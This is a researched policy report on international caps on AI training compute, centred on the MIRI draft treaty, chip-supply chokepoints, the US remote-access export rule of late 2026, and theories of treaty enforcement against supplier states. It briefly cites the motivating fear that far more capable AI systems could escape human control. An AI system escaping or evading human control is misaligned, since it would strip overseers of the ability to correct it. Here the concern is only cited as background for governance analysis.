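# Who enforces AI compute caps against the states that control the chip chokepoints

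## Compute caps and the use of chip supply to enforce them

A compute cap is an agreed limit on the computing power anyone may use to train an AI model, or on the AI chips a state may hold or run unmonitored. Researchers have proposed such caps since at least 2023, mainly because they fear AI systems far more capable than people could escape human control. Many proposals rely on chip supply for enforcement, because a few firms in a few countries make the chips, and the governments of those countries can stop deliveries to a state that breaks the cap.

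The caps exist only as draft treaties. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is one of the most detailed. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from advanced AI, and it would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

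### Counting compute

A developer trains an AI model by running data through it and repeatedly adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A large model has hundreds of billions of parameters, and each round of adjustment takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. Engineers measure the size of a training run by the total number of these floating-point operations, or FLOP. A run of 10^24 FLOP takes a trillion trillion operations.

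Chips differ in speed, so a treaty that limits hardware also needs a common unit of capacity. Scher and colleagues use the H100, a data-centre chip made for AI by the American company Nvidia, which performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A stock of chips with the combined speed of 1,000 H100s counts as 1,000 H100-equivalents, whatever the chips are. The two units are connected by a simple product:

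training FLOP = number of chips × peak operations per second × share of peak speed achieved × seconds

An H100 runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones. If a developer trains in 8-bit format at half the peak speed, each chip delivers about 990 trillion operations per second, and 16 chips deliver about 1.6 × 10^16. At that rate, the 16 chips take 7.3 days to complete 10^22 FLOP and two years to complete 10^24.

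A developer might get around a compute cap by switching number formats to make the same run look smaller. The MIRI draft guards against this by counting either the operations actually performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. American export officials instead use total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on, so an H100 scores 15,840 in both 8-bit and 16-bit formats.

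### The cap in the MIRI draft

Scher and colleagues attach obligations to five levels of compute:

| Activity | Obligation |
|---|---|
| Training below 10^22 FLOP | None |
| Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval by inspectors and use of approved techniques only |
| Training above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model that predates the treaty | Banned |
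| Any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents | Placement in a declared, monitored facility within 120 days |

These numbers are the authors' best guesses. They would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it, so they use compute as a proxy. The cap is low by present standards. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that they place near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. According to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10^25 FLOP by 2025, beginning with OpenAI's GPT-4. The cap would therefore forbid training runs a tenth the size of those that several companies have already completed.

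One reason for setting the cap so low is that algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls about threefold each year. A model that takes 10^24 FLOP to train when the treaty begins would take roughly a ninth of that two years later, so a fixed cap would permit steadily more capable systems. The draft therefore also restricts research into better training methods and lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds for thirty days in an emergency.

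An Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, has authority over all this. Its proactive decisions require consensus, and either member can veto the decisions of the technical body that runs the monitoring. Even an individual run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. The Council can admit other states, and the authors expect that countries with "specific leverage over AI development" might join. Taiwan's contested status poses a separate difficulty. The authors point out that Taiwan accepts nuclear inspections under a three-way arrangement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency, although it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and they suggest something similar for chips.

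Before the MIRI draft, Miotti (2023) proposed the same ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, with national regulation of systems above 10^21. He defined FLOP by 32-bit arithmetic and had the parties meet every year in Geneva to review the numbers. His treaty text requires states to report where their large concentrations of chips are and to negotiate in good faith over an agency that would verify compliance. Parties must settle disputes by negotiation "or by other peaceful means". The text has almost no provisions for dealing with a state that breaks the cap, and much of the MIRI draft, which runs to fifty-odd pages, is an attempt to supply them.

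### Why a cap might be checkable

The main reason to think inspectors could verify a compute cap, but not, say, a ban on a particular algorithm, is that AI chips are physical objects, while anyone can copy software and send it across a border unseen. The chips are also expensive and specialised, and developers of leading models need thousands of them in one place with a heavy supply of electricity.

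Whether that reasoning holds depends on the size of the cluster. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, because of their footprint and power draw, and that intelligence services could probably find ones with 10,000. They are unsure about clusters of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be quite difficult to find. By the arithmetic above, 1,000 H100s would pass 10^24 FLOP in about twelve days and 100 would do so in about four months, so a cluster small enough to escape satellites and power meters could still break the cap.

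Looking for buildings is therefore not enough, so the draft relies heavily on tracking the chips themselves. Each party would have to hand over a register of its clusters, with serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Monitoring of new chips would run from the factory to installation. To trace chips already sold, governments would use sales records, interviews with data-centre technicians and whistleblower tips, backed by short-notice inspections of suspected sites. Inspectors would then check what the declared chips were doing, for example by measuring power use or rerunning a declared task to see whether the result matched.

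Tracking from the factory is feasible because there are so few factories. That same concentration is what makes a supply penalty possible.

### Refusing chips as a penalty

US companies, chiefly Nvidia, design most AI chips. The Dutch company ASML builds the world's only extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns onto silicon. Taiwan's TSMC makes around 90 percent of the advanced logic chips that serve as the main processors. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung are two of the three main producers of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor.

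Steps like these are chokepoints because so few firms can perform them that their governments can deny the product to everyone else. A supplier state has legal control over at least one chokepoint, while a buyer state controls none and must import its AI chips. The four supplier states also rely on one another. China fits neither description neatly because it has an emerging chip industry but still seeks foreign chips and machines.

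A supply cut-off denies a state chips, chipmaking machines, parts, software or servicing because it has broken the agreement. A government does this through export licensing, which makes it illegal to sell certain goods without its permission, and then refuses permission for sales to that state. For the cut-off to work, the seller has to know who the real customer is, and other possible sellers have to refuse too, or the buyer will go elsewhere.

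Under the MIRI draft, transfers of chips between parties have a presumption of approval, although the technical body must approve and track each one. Transfers of chipmaking machines have no such presumption and need the consensus of the Council, which would consider whether the recipient might divert the machines or leave the treaty. Scher and colleagues treat machines more strictly because a chip is useful for only a few years, while a factory can produce chips for many. Transfers of either to states outside the treaty would face a presumption of denial.

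These rules work mainly against outsiders. The proposed nonproliferation measures "focus primarily on states that are not part of the agreement", and access to chips is meant to give those states a reason to join. The precedents cited for the measures were also aimed at outsiders. The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, for instance, was a Western arrangement to keep sensitive technology from the Communist bloc during the Cold War. Cutting off a party that broke the cap would be less direct. The technical body could withhold approval of a transfer, the Council could call for sanctions, or the party would be treated as an outsider if it left the treaty.

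A cut-off also acts slowly, because it stops new deliveries but leaves a state with the chips it already has running. Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100-equivalents when its suppliers stop shipping. Working together at the efficiency assumed above, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours and one a hundred times larger in about twelve days. Losing its suppliers would not prevent a state with a large stock from breaching the cap, or even delay the breach much. The state would fall behind later, as its chips age and other countries install better ones. Supply denial is therefore a strong barrier against a state with few chips, but at best a deterrent against a state with many, and only if that state expects to need more chips from abroad.

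### The American rule on remote access

In November 2026 the United States introduced a rule that shows how far a supplier state can extend this kind of control and where it stops. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs American export controls, already restricted sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent time on the same chips in overseas data centres. According to The Straits Times' *China’s Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had forecast that rented overseas capacity would supply nearly a third of China's advanced compute by the end of 2027, and smuggled chips another 7 percent.

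BIS released the new rule on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that covered chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives a company from a listed country access to more than 12 million TPP. The list includes China and Macau, and it covers any company that is headquartered in a listed country or whose ultimate parent is. Twelve million TPP equals roughly 760 H100s. The rule limits access to hardware and does not cap training, but a cluster of that size could pass the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in a little over two weeks.

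The rule covers chips even after they are sold, including those installed years ago. A data centre in another country needs American permission to start renting its American chips to a Chinese company above the threshold. Data centres that were already doing so have 90 days from the effective date to obtain a licence. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that operators who fail to do so risk restrictions on their future purchases, and that countries which tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and trade blacklisting. A supplier state can therefore influence how chips it does not own are used, provided that their owner wants to buy more.

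BIS also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a higher risk of diversion. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. Companies headquartered in the United States can avoid the requirement for the first five countries by filing monthly reports. As expected of an export control, the rule does not limit how much compute an American company may use at home, but this matters for anyone who hopes to build a treaty on such controls.

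Its legal basis is open to dispute. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the provider ships nothing to the customer. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had supported a bill to give it this authority, apparently because it believed the law needed to change.

Politics also affects the timing of such measures. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, yet by November 2026 the Treasury Secretary was complaining that Commerce had been late to restrict sales to it. The Korea Times' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* reports that President Trump suggested the Commerce Secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. China warned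 of countermeasures against the new rule, then extended a pause on its own export curbs on gallium, germanium and antimony, which are used in chipmaking. The Straits Times report describes the extension as a sign that Beijing would keep the trade truce for now.

Unlike a treaty penalty, the rule lets the United States deny compute to Chinese companies because they are Chinese, whatever size of model they train, so China could not recover access by keeping to a cap. A treaty penalty would still use much the same tools: licences, checks on who owns the customer, and the threat of losing future supply.

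### Where matters stood in late 2026

At the beginning of December 2026, no international compute cap was in force, and no government had announced negotiations on one. The closest the United States had come to a commitment was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September with the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Meta and xAI. *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published in Homeland Security News Wire by a writer who had worked on binding security agreements for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, examines the accord's wording. In the accord, the companies "believe" that each of them "should" adopt certain controls and audits, and the word "will" appears only in a promise to meet regularly about standards. The accord is not legally binding, and it creates no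 obligation between states because its other signatories are companies.

Talks between the United States and China have produced more, though nothing on compute. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. They also agreed to a dialogue about the risks and benefits of what the Trump administration calls super intelligence, with the next exchange due by November, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). These steps resemble the early stages of the path MIRI imagines, in which the two countries first open channels between officials and only later negotiate verifiable limits on training.

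Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed a human should always take part in major military decisions involving AI, and that this understanding would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance (TechRadar, *US government says Trump and Xi both believe humans should always be*). China's official account of the meeting did not mention AI chips (CNA, *Warm embrace, fragile truce*).

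Trump bluntly rejected anything resembling a cap, telling Asia-Pacific leaders on the same day that his government opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, as Korea JoongAng Daily's *Trump hails ‘super intelligence’ while calls for caution at APEC summit* reports. He and Xi were due to meet again in December, at a Group of 20 gathering in Florida.

A treaty on the MIRI model would require the US and Chinese governments to change their minds greatly, as Scher and colleagues accept. Even then, it would be difficult to use chip supply as a penalty against the states that control it. If Brazil or Indonesia exceeded the cap, the supplier states could stop selling it chips. But the United States, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea are the supplier states, and if one of them exceeded the cap, it is unclear who would apply the penalty.

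## The argument that a supplier state faces no supply penalty

In full, the doubt about supplier states is a short argument:

1. The main penalty for breaking the cap is exclusion from chip supply.
2. Exclusion hurts only a state that others can exclude.
3. Nobody can exclude a supplier state from what it makes itself.
4. A supplier state that breaks the cap therefore faces no supply penalty.
5. When breaking an obligation pays and carries no penalty, a state will break it.

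If this argument is right, a supplier state will break the cap whenever it benefits from doing so. Even if the United States and Brazil signed the same agreement, only Brazil would have a reason to obey it.

The argument has a gap between steps 4 and 5. Step 4 shows only that a supplier state would keep its chips, but step 5 is about obligations that carry no penalty at all. A state that kept every chip could still face tariffs, lose its allies' trust or see its rivals abandon the cap. The conclusion follows only if these penalties together are too small to outweigh the gain from breaking the cap.

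Supply is also less central to the existing proposals than step 1 suggests. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements. Only three include export controls on AI chips, and only two include controls on chipmaking machines. The paper treats these controls mainly as a way to keep new chips inside a monitoring system. Under the MIRI draft, according to Scher and colleagues, governments would first respond to a violator with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and could escalate to other ways to "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work.

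Still, unlike ordinary sanctions, a supply cut-off gradually takes away the means to breach the cap. A tariff on cars, for example, costs a government money but does not slow a training run. A state that makes its own chips would escape both the punishment and the loss of computing capacity.

### Outcasting

Hathaway and Shapiro (2011), in *Outcasting*, set out the general theory behind enforcing a treaty by exclusion. They argue that police are only one way to enforce a rule, and that a community can also punish a rule-breaker by "denying the disobedient the benefits of social cooperation and membership". Outcasting, as they call this, requires no violence, and the body that makes the rules can leave the punishment to its members. They find examples in medieval Iceland, church law and modern institutions such as the World Trade Organization (WTO). Their theory is a reply to sceptics, who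 have long argued that international law is not really law because no international police force makes states obey it.

The example closest to a chip cut-off is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Parties may trade some of these chemicals only with other parties. If a party breaks its limits, the treaty organisation can suspend its trading rights, and the others must then stop trading with it. The drafters needed such a penalty because the treaty's main benefit, an intact ozone layer, protects everyone, including violators. They therefore made trade in the chemicals a benefit that the parties could withhold.

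A compute cap has the same structure. If it prevents a dangerous AI system, it protects the states that break it as well as those that comply. Access to chips is the private benefit that other states can take away.

Outcasting fails when other states have no benefits left to withdraw. In 2011, Hathaway and Shapiro gave the example of Burma, which was already so isolated that few remained. A state that made all its own chips would be equally hard to punish with a chip embargo, although it might be open to many other kinds of pressure.

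The theory also shows why it matters where the chips come from. Outcasting works without force when the benefit depends entirely on the states doing the excluding. In a boycott, for instance, the sellers only have to stop selling. Outcasting works less well when the outcast can carry on without those states. Under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, a port state must forbid a substandard tanker to sail until the owner repairs it. The crew could leave anyway, so the port state may have to seize the ship.

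An embargo on chips for Brazil would be a boycott, but if Taiwan broke the cap, its factories could go on making processors, and other governments would, like the port state, be telling someone else to stop. Koopmanschap and Barten think the parties could, in the worst case, halt the production of new chips, but they assess only technical feasibility and leave sovereignty aside. The legal power to close a plant belongs to the government on whose territory it stands, which in this case is the violator. Other states could still withhold machines, parts and servicing, so step 3 depends on how much of the production chain a single state controls.

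Another weakness Hathaway and Shapiro identify is that the more a state contributes to a group, the more the other members lose by excluding it. Antigua won a WTO case against the United States over restrictions on internet gambling sites run from the island. An arbitrator allowed it to suspend up to $21 million a year of its intellectual-property obligations towards the United States, but it had not done so by the time they wrote. The United States supplied 58.2 percent of Antigua's imports in 2007 and bought 23.5 percent of its exports.

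Antigua had permission to punish the United States but chose not to. Even if a supplier state needed foreign parts, the states that make them might likewise choose not to cut it off, to avoid losing its trade.

### A worked example

A simple inequality shows how these considerations fit together. Suppose a state gains G from breaking the cap. Others catch it with probability p, and it then loses S in supply and R in all other ways, such as sanctions, a damaged reputation or rivals leaving the cap. The threat deters it if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

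p(S + R) ≥ G

The underlying rule comes from work on treaty enforcement. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* that a punishment must take away at least as much as the violator could gain from the violation. The punishment need not match the harm to other states, and its fairness does not affect whether it deters. The factor p accounts for the chance that the violation goes unnoticed.

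Let G be 10, p be 0.8 and R be 4. These numbers are illustrative and do not estimate anything about real states.

| State | S | p(S + R) | Does the threat deter it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer state | 15 | 15.2 | Yes |
| Partly dependent supplier state | 9 | 10.4 | Just |
| Self-sufficient supplier state | 0 | 3.2 | No |

To deter the self-sufficient state, R would have to be at least 12.5, about three times the value assumed here. The partly dependent state shows that a supplier can be deterred without relying on others for everything. With these numbers, any supply loss of 8.5 or more is enough. Step 3 is therefore a matter of degree, and a state that controls an important chokepoint could still have a lot to lose.

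The margin is thin, though. If p fell from 0.8 to 0.75, the partly dependent state's expected loss would drop to 9.75 and it would break the cap. The example also assumes that other suppliers always cut off a violator they catch. If the state thought the chance of this was only even, the supply loss would count for 4.5 instead of 9, and its total expected loss would be 6.8. Delay has a similar effect, since a state with a large installed stock of chips may get what it wanted from the breach before the cut-off hurts.

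G is the hardest of these quantities to estimate because it depends on what a government believes. Scher and colleagues think that anyone who built superintelligence with present methods would endanger everyone, including themselves. A government that agreed would see no gain in a breach that led there, so it would need no penalty to deter it. A government that expected to control the result could see an enormous gain. Scher and colleagues accept that a superintelligence that did what its owners wanted might give them "unrivalled economic, military, or technological power", and no loss of trade would outweigh that. Penalties therefore matter most for governments between these views, and for smaller breaches that promise only a commercial lead.

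### Exclusion, punishment and detection

A state that cannot be cut off from supply is not necessarily beyond all punishment or able to cheat unnoticed. In the inequality, its S is zero, but it may still lose R. For a state beyond any punishment, S and R are both zero. If nobody detects the breach, p is zero and the size of the penalties makes no difference.

These conditions call for different remedies. More inspectors would not deter the self-sufficient state in the table, because it would gain 10 and lose only 4 even if detection were certain. It could break the cap openly. Dependence on foreign chips would not deter a buyer state that expects to avoid detection. If the probability of detection, p, were 0.5, the buyer state's expected loss would be 9.5, slightly less than its gain.

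A state that is safe from a chip embargo can still be vulnerable to other kinds of pressure. *On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) recounts how American pressure in the 1970s ended South Korean and Taiwanese programmes to build reprocessing plants, which can extract plutonium for weapons from spent nuclear fuel. South Korea and Taiwan are now supplier states, and both still rely on American military support. A threat to cut that support might deter them from exceeding a compute cap even if nobody could interrupt their chip production.

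The United States is a harder case. It could use its seat on the MIRI draft's Executive Council to block a call for sanctions against itself, and China could do the same. Other states would then have to decide on penalties outside the Council and face American retaliation.

The chance of detection depends mostly on how many chips a state uses and how well it hides them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI, a research group that traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but located only 15 percent of the total in specific buildings. Epoch looked only for large sites and used public sources, so governments with spies and legal powers could presumably find more. If developers come to need fewer chips to train dangerous models, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden chips to fail before other parts of enforcement do.

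A supplier state may have an advantage because a government with authority over a chip factory might divert some of the chips before anyone registers them. Foreign inspectors on the production line would make this harder, but they would help only against a government that wanted to hide its breach.

### Whether states keep agreements without coercion

Step 5 is a claim about how states behave, and scholars of treaties disagree about it. Chayes and Chayes start from the opposite assumption, that states tend to keep their agreements. They admit that nobody can prove this by counting cases, since it is unclear, for example, how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They prefer the assumption because it fits the way governments work. Officials cannot weigh the pros and cons of every rule each day, so they follow the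 existing ones, and anyone who proposes an outright violation faces a "heavy burden of persuasion". States also choose which treaties to join, and they spend years negotiating terms that suit them.

On this view, governments seldom break a treaty on purpose. Chayes and Chayes cite a survey of two centuries of American foreign relations in which the political scientist Robert Keohane found only forty theoretically interesting cases where compliance with an inconvenient commitment was seriously in doubt. Governments more often fail to comply because the treaty is ambiguous, or because they lack the means to carry it out or need more time. Sanctions are "costly, difficult to mobilize, and of doubtful efficacy", and governments rarely use them. If so, a supplier state's immunity to one kind of sanction would matter much less than the five-step argument implies.

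Their account also suggests a powerful state might interpret a compute cap loosely instead of openly breaking it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration wanted to develop missile defences in space, although the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty with the Soviet Union restricted their testing. The administration set up a legal unit in the Defense Department to check each test against detailed rules, and then declared the programme compliant. The rules were secret and no Soviet lawyer had approved them. A compute cap would leave similar room for interpretation. The MIRI draft, for instance, lets its technical body exempt activities it considers safe, such as work on medical technology or self-driving vehicles, and governments could argue at length over what qualifies.

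Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally good but argue that enforcement still matters. In their analogy, a school orchestra that cuts its rehearsals and still makes few mistakes may have switched to easier pieces. States may likewise keep their treaties because they mostly sign ones that require little of them. The right question is how far a treaty makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues call this the depth of cooperation.

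In one model, two countries would each charge high tariffs if they had no agreement. Each gains if both cut their tariffs, but gains more if only the other does. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for a time. A cut of 5 percent can be sustained only if the punishment lasts two periods. Deeper cuts need longer punishments because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Even a permanent return to high tariffs cannot sustain a cut of more than about 37 percent. The exact figures depend on the assumptions, including a 5 percent discount on each future period.

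Their review of arms control partly supports the argument. The first American-Soviet agreement on strategic weapons, SALT I, froze land-based missile launchers at roughly the numbers the two sides already had or were building. The second, SALT II, allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent. Neither side needed much coercion to accept limits that closely matched its plans.

Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent for setting a cap below existing levels, because it required naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships. Downs and colleagues describe it as both the most ambitious arms control agreement ever made and the one with the most compliance problems. Two American aircraft carriers displaced nearly 36,000 tons, although the limit was 33,000, and a Japanese cruiser was 20 percent larger than announced. The United States failed to detect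 most of Japan's violations, and domestic politics discouraged it from responding to those it knew about.

The history of oil pollution at sea supports the same conclusion, though less clearly. Until 1978, governments tried to limit the amount of oil that tankers could discharge, but tankers discharged three to thirty times the legal amount. MARPOL then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and ports could detain ships without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Compliance became almost perfect. But the new rule was also easier to check, since an inspector in port can see a tank but not a discharge in mid-ocean, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the penalty alone.

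The Montreal Protocol is weaker evidence for outcasting than Hathaway and Shapiro suggest. Downs and colleagues point out that most of the cuts in the regulated chemicals came before states ratified it, so they may have had little temptation to cheat even without its trade penalties.

The thesis of Downs and colleagues also has exceptions. A late Cold War treaty removed a whole class of missiles from Europe, and the START agreement cut nuclear warheads by about 40 percent, both without strong enforcement provisions. Downs and colleagues suspect that these treaties look deeper than they were, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept building weapons was collapsing. If they are right, there are few clear cases of deep arms control from which to draw a rule.

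The MIRI cap would be very deep, since it is set well below the largest existing training runs. On the evidence of Downs and colleagues, a state that still wanted to make such runs would probably comply only if threatened with a penalty. Their work does not imply that the penalty must be a loss of chips. In the tariff model, the only punishment is that the other country stops cooperating, and they think decentralised responses like this are probably the most effective kind in practice. Step 5 therefore gives a supplier state a reason to break the cap only if R is also small.

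The dispute over a Soviet radar shows how such a penalty can work on a state that supplies itself. The ABM Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of a country's territory and face outwards. In the 1980s the Soviet Union built one near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border and pointing across Siberia. Other states could not punish it by withholding radars, because it made its own. The United States stayed in the treaty but tied progress on future arms agreements to the radar. The Soviet government first claimed that the radar tracked objects in space, then admitted the breach and agreed to remove it. Chayes and Chayes note that the dispute went on for years. The radar was still there to dismantle when it ended, whereas a forbidden training run could be over in weeks and leave behind a model that is easy to copy.

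## Whether any state could make AI chips without the others

No supplier state makes everything that goes into an AI chip. Step 3 of the argument is right that nobody can exclude a supplier state from what it makes itself, but Dutch lithography machines and South Korean memory cannot train a model on their own. To be safe from a supply cut-off, a state would have to produce finished AI chips and keep producing them after foreign parts, materials and engineers stopped arriving.

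A finished AI chip combines three products, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks separately. Logic dies, small pieces of silicon, do the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) feed them data. Advanced packaging joins the two closely enough for data to move between them quickly. A shortage of any of these delays the whole chip. Manufacturers also need a design, software to lay it out, many kinds of machines, and very pure silicon and chemicals.

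| State | What it controls | What it needs from others |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip design, design software, machines for etching and deposition, some memory | Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, most advanced logic, packaging and HBM, Japanese materials |
| Netherlands | EUV machines | Finished AI chips, German optics and lasers, the American light source |
| Taiwan | Most advanced logic and packaging | Machines, design software, most HBM, Japanese materials |
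| South Korea | Most HBM, some advanced logic | Machines, design software, Japanese materials, most of its AI chips |

### The Netherlands

ASML's monopoly gives the Netherlands great power over other countries' chip production, but ASML depends on foreign suppliers. Inside an EUV machine, a laser turns droplets of molten tin into plasma that gives off ultraviolet light. Mirrors carry the light to a patterned plate, called a mask, and then to the silicon wafer. Two German companies supply the laser and the mirrors. Trumpf makes the laser, and Zeiss makes the mirrors, which have to be extraordinarily smooth. The light source comes from Cymer, an American company in San Diego that ASML bought in 2013. Germany or the United States could therefore stop ASML from completing new machines by refusing to license the export of parts.

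Even if the Netherlands had every part it needed, it would have no AI chips, because no Dutch plant makes advanced logic or HBM. Building one would take years and require machines from the United States and Japan as well as from ASML. A chip embargo would therefore affect the Netherlands as directly as it would affect Brazil. The Dutch government might deter an embargo by threatening to withhold ASML's machines, but the country would still be unable to make the chips itself.

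### Taiwan, South Korea and their Japanese suppliers

Taiwan comes much closer to making a complete chip. TSMC dominates CoWoS, the packaging process used for leading AI chips, and Koopmanschap and Barten see no current alternative with comparable scale or yield (the share of manufactured chips that work). After a cut-off, TSMC could keep making designs already in production because it has the masks for them. Memory would be a problem because only three companies make HBM on a large scale, and two are South Korean. The third, Micron, is American but makes some of its memory in Taiwan. The Taiwanese government could seize those plants, but it would have to run them without Micron's support.

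TSMC also relies on foreign machines. *Why America Wins*, an essay from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, places the company within the American sphere of influence because its equipment comes from the United States and its allies. This gives Washington leverage, but TSMC already owns the machines in its plants, and an embargo would not stop them immediately.

South Korean companies can carry out all the main steps in making an AI chip, but they need imported machines. SK Hynix and Samsung make HBM, and Samsung also makes advanced logic and packages chips, although on a much smaller scale than TSMC. Samsung manufactures an AI chip designed by the South Korean start-up Rebellions and supplies the memory for it. SK Hynix, however, depends on TSMC for the logic layer at the bottom of its newest memory stacks.

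Both countries depend heavily on Japan. According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, Japan contributed 24 percent of the value added in chipmaking equipment in 2024, as much as all of Europe, while the United States contributed 41 percent. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes nearly all the machines that coat wafers for EUV printing. Other Japanese companies make about half of the world's silicon wafers and most of the coating, a light-sensitive chemical called photoresist. Japan could therefore disrupt production in Taiwan or South Korea without help from the Netherlands.

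### How long the plants could keep running

A cut-off would stop a plant sooner or later depending on what the plant could no longer buy. Chemicals would probably run out first. Photoresist deteriorates in storage, often within a year, which limits how much a manufacturer can stockpile. Spare parts would run short as machines broke down. New machines would matter last, because a plant in good repair can run for years without new ones, although it could not expand or move to more advanced chips.

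EUV machines need constant maintenance. For example, tin from the droplets collects on the mirror nearest the light source, and engineers have to clean or replace it. ASML keeps its own staff at customers' plants to do such work. If 5 percent of a plant's working machines failed each month and nobody could repair them, about 54 percent would still be running after a year and 29 percent after two. The 5 percent is only an illustration, but it shows how a plant could lose nearly half its capacity in a year and still produce a great many chips in the meantime. The plant could slow the decline by taking parts from broken machines, but production needs every type of machine, so the early loss of one type could leave all the others idle.

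China is a partial test of whether a state could make AI chips without the others. Since 2022 the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan to deny China advanced chipmaking machines, yet China's main chip manufacturer, SMIC, still produces 7-nanometre chips, a few generations behind TSMC's best. The test is only partial because ASML still sells some older types of machine to China, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*, a commentary that draws on Epoch AI and other analysts. ASML expects China to account for about 20 percent of its net sales in 2026, including servicing.

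A complete cut-off would be much harsher. Judging by how these plants work, TSMC or Samsung would probably lose most of its leading-edge production within a year or two of losing materials, parts and engineers at the same time. A government that planned its breach could gain some months by stockpiling. If only one supplier state took part, production might continue for much longer, depending on what that state supplied.

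### The United States and its new plants

According to American Action Forum, chips designed by three American companies provided 96 percent of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, with Nvidia at 67 percent, Google at 18 percent and Amazon at 11 percent. These figures sort chips by designer, though the forum presents them as American control of computing capacity. The designers pay TSMC to manufacture nearly all of the chips. The United States also has three of the five largest makers of chipmaking equipment (Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA) and the two leading suppliers of design software, Synopsys and Cadence.

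The United States is weakest in manufacturing. TSMC began producing advanced chips in Arizona in late 2024, and in October 2025 it and Nvidia presented the first wafer made there for Blackwell, Nvidia's then-current generation of AI chips. The wafers still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. Amkor, an American packaging company, began building a plant in Arizona that month and planned to open it in 2028. Micron, also American, has made most of its advanced memory in Taiwan and Japan. *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race*, an undated letter published by the education company DeepLearning.AI when one Arizona plant was running, lists problems with training, workplace culture, permits and suppliers. It concludes that Arizona was still far from being able to replace Taiwan.

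The new plants change who could stop production. Taiwan could refuse to export chips to the United States from its own factories, but it could not block shipments from a factory in Arizona. It could tell TSMC to call its engineers home, but the American government could respond by taking over the plant. Production there would still require Dutch machines and Japanese chemicals. TSMC said in 2025 that Arizona would eventually have about 30 percent of its capacity for its most advanced chips, at 2 nanometres and beyond. That could supply a large national programme if packaging and memory plants were built in the United States too.

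A report summarised in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed to semiconductor supply shocks as the United States. The report traces chips through input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, and models both a shock in Taiwan and a decoupling of trade. The figure is relative, so it does not show that the United States could cope without Taiwan.

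In *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, the research firm Rhodium Group doubts that the United States could match China's industrial scale alone, arguing that no single Western market has enough demand to cut costs, pay for research and justify the plants. This objection may be weaker for AI chips than for other parts of the industry, because American demand for them is so large. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter using Epoch AI's data, reports that 78 percent of the world's new AI computing power went to the United States in the first half of 2026. American buyers could keep domestic plants busy, but they could not build EUV machines. If ASML withdrew its help, American companies would have to recreate decades of Dutch and German engineering.

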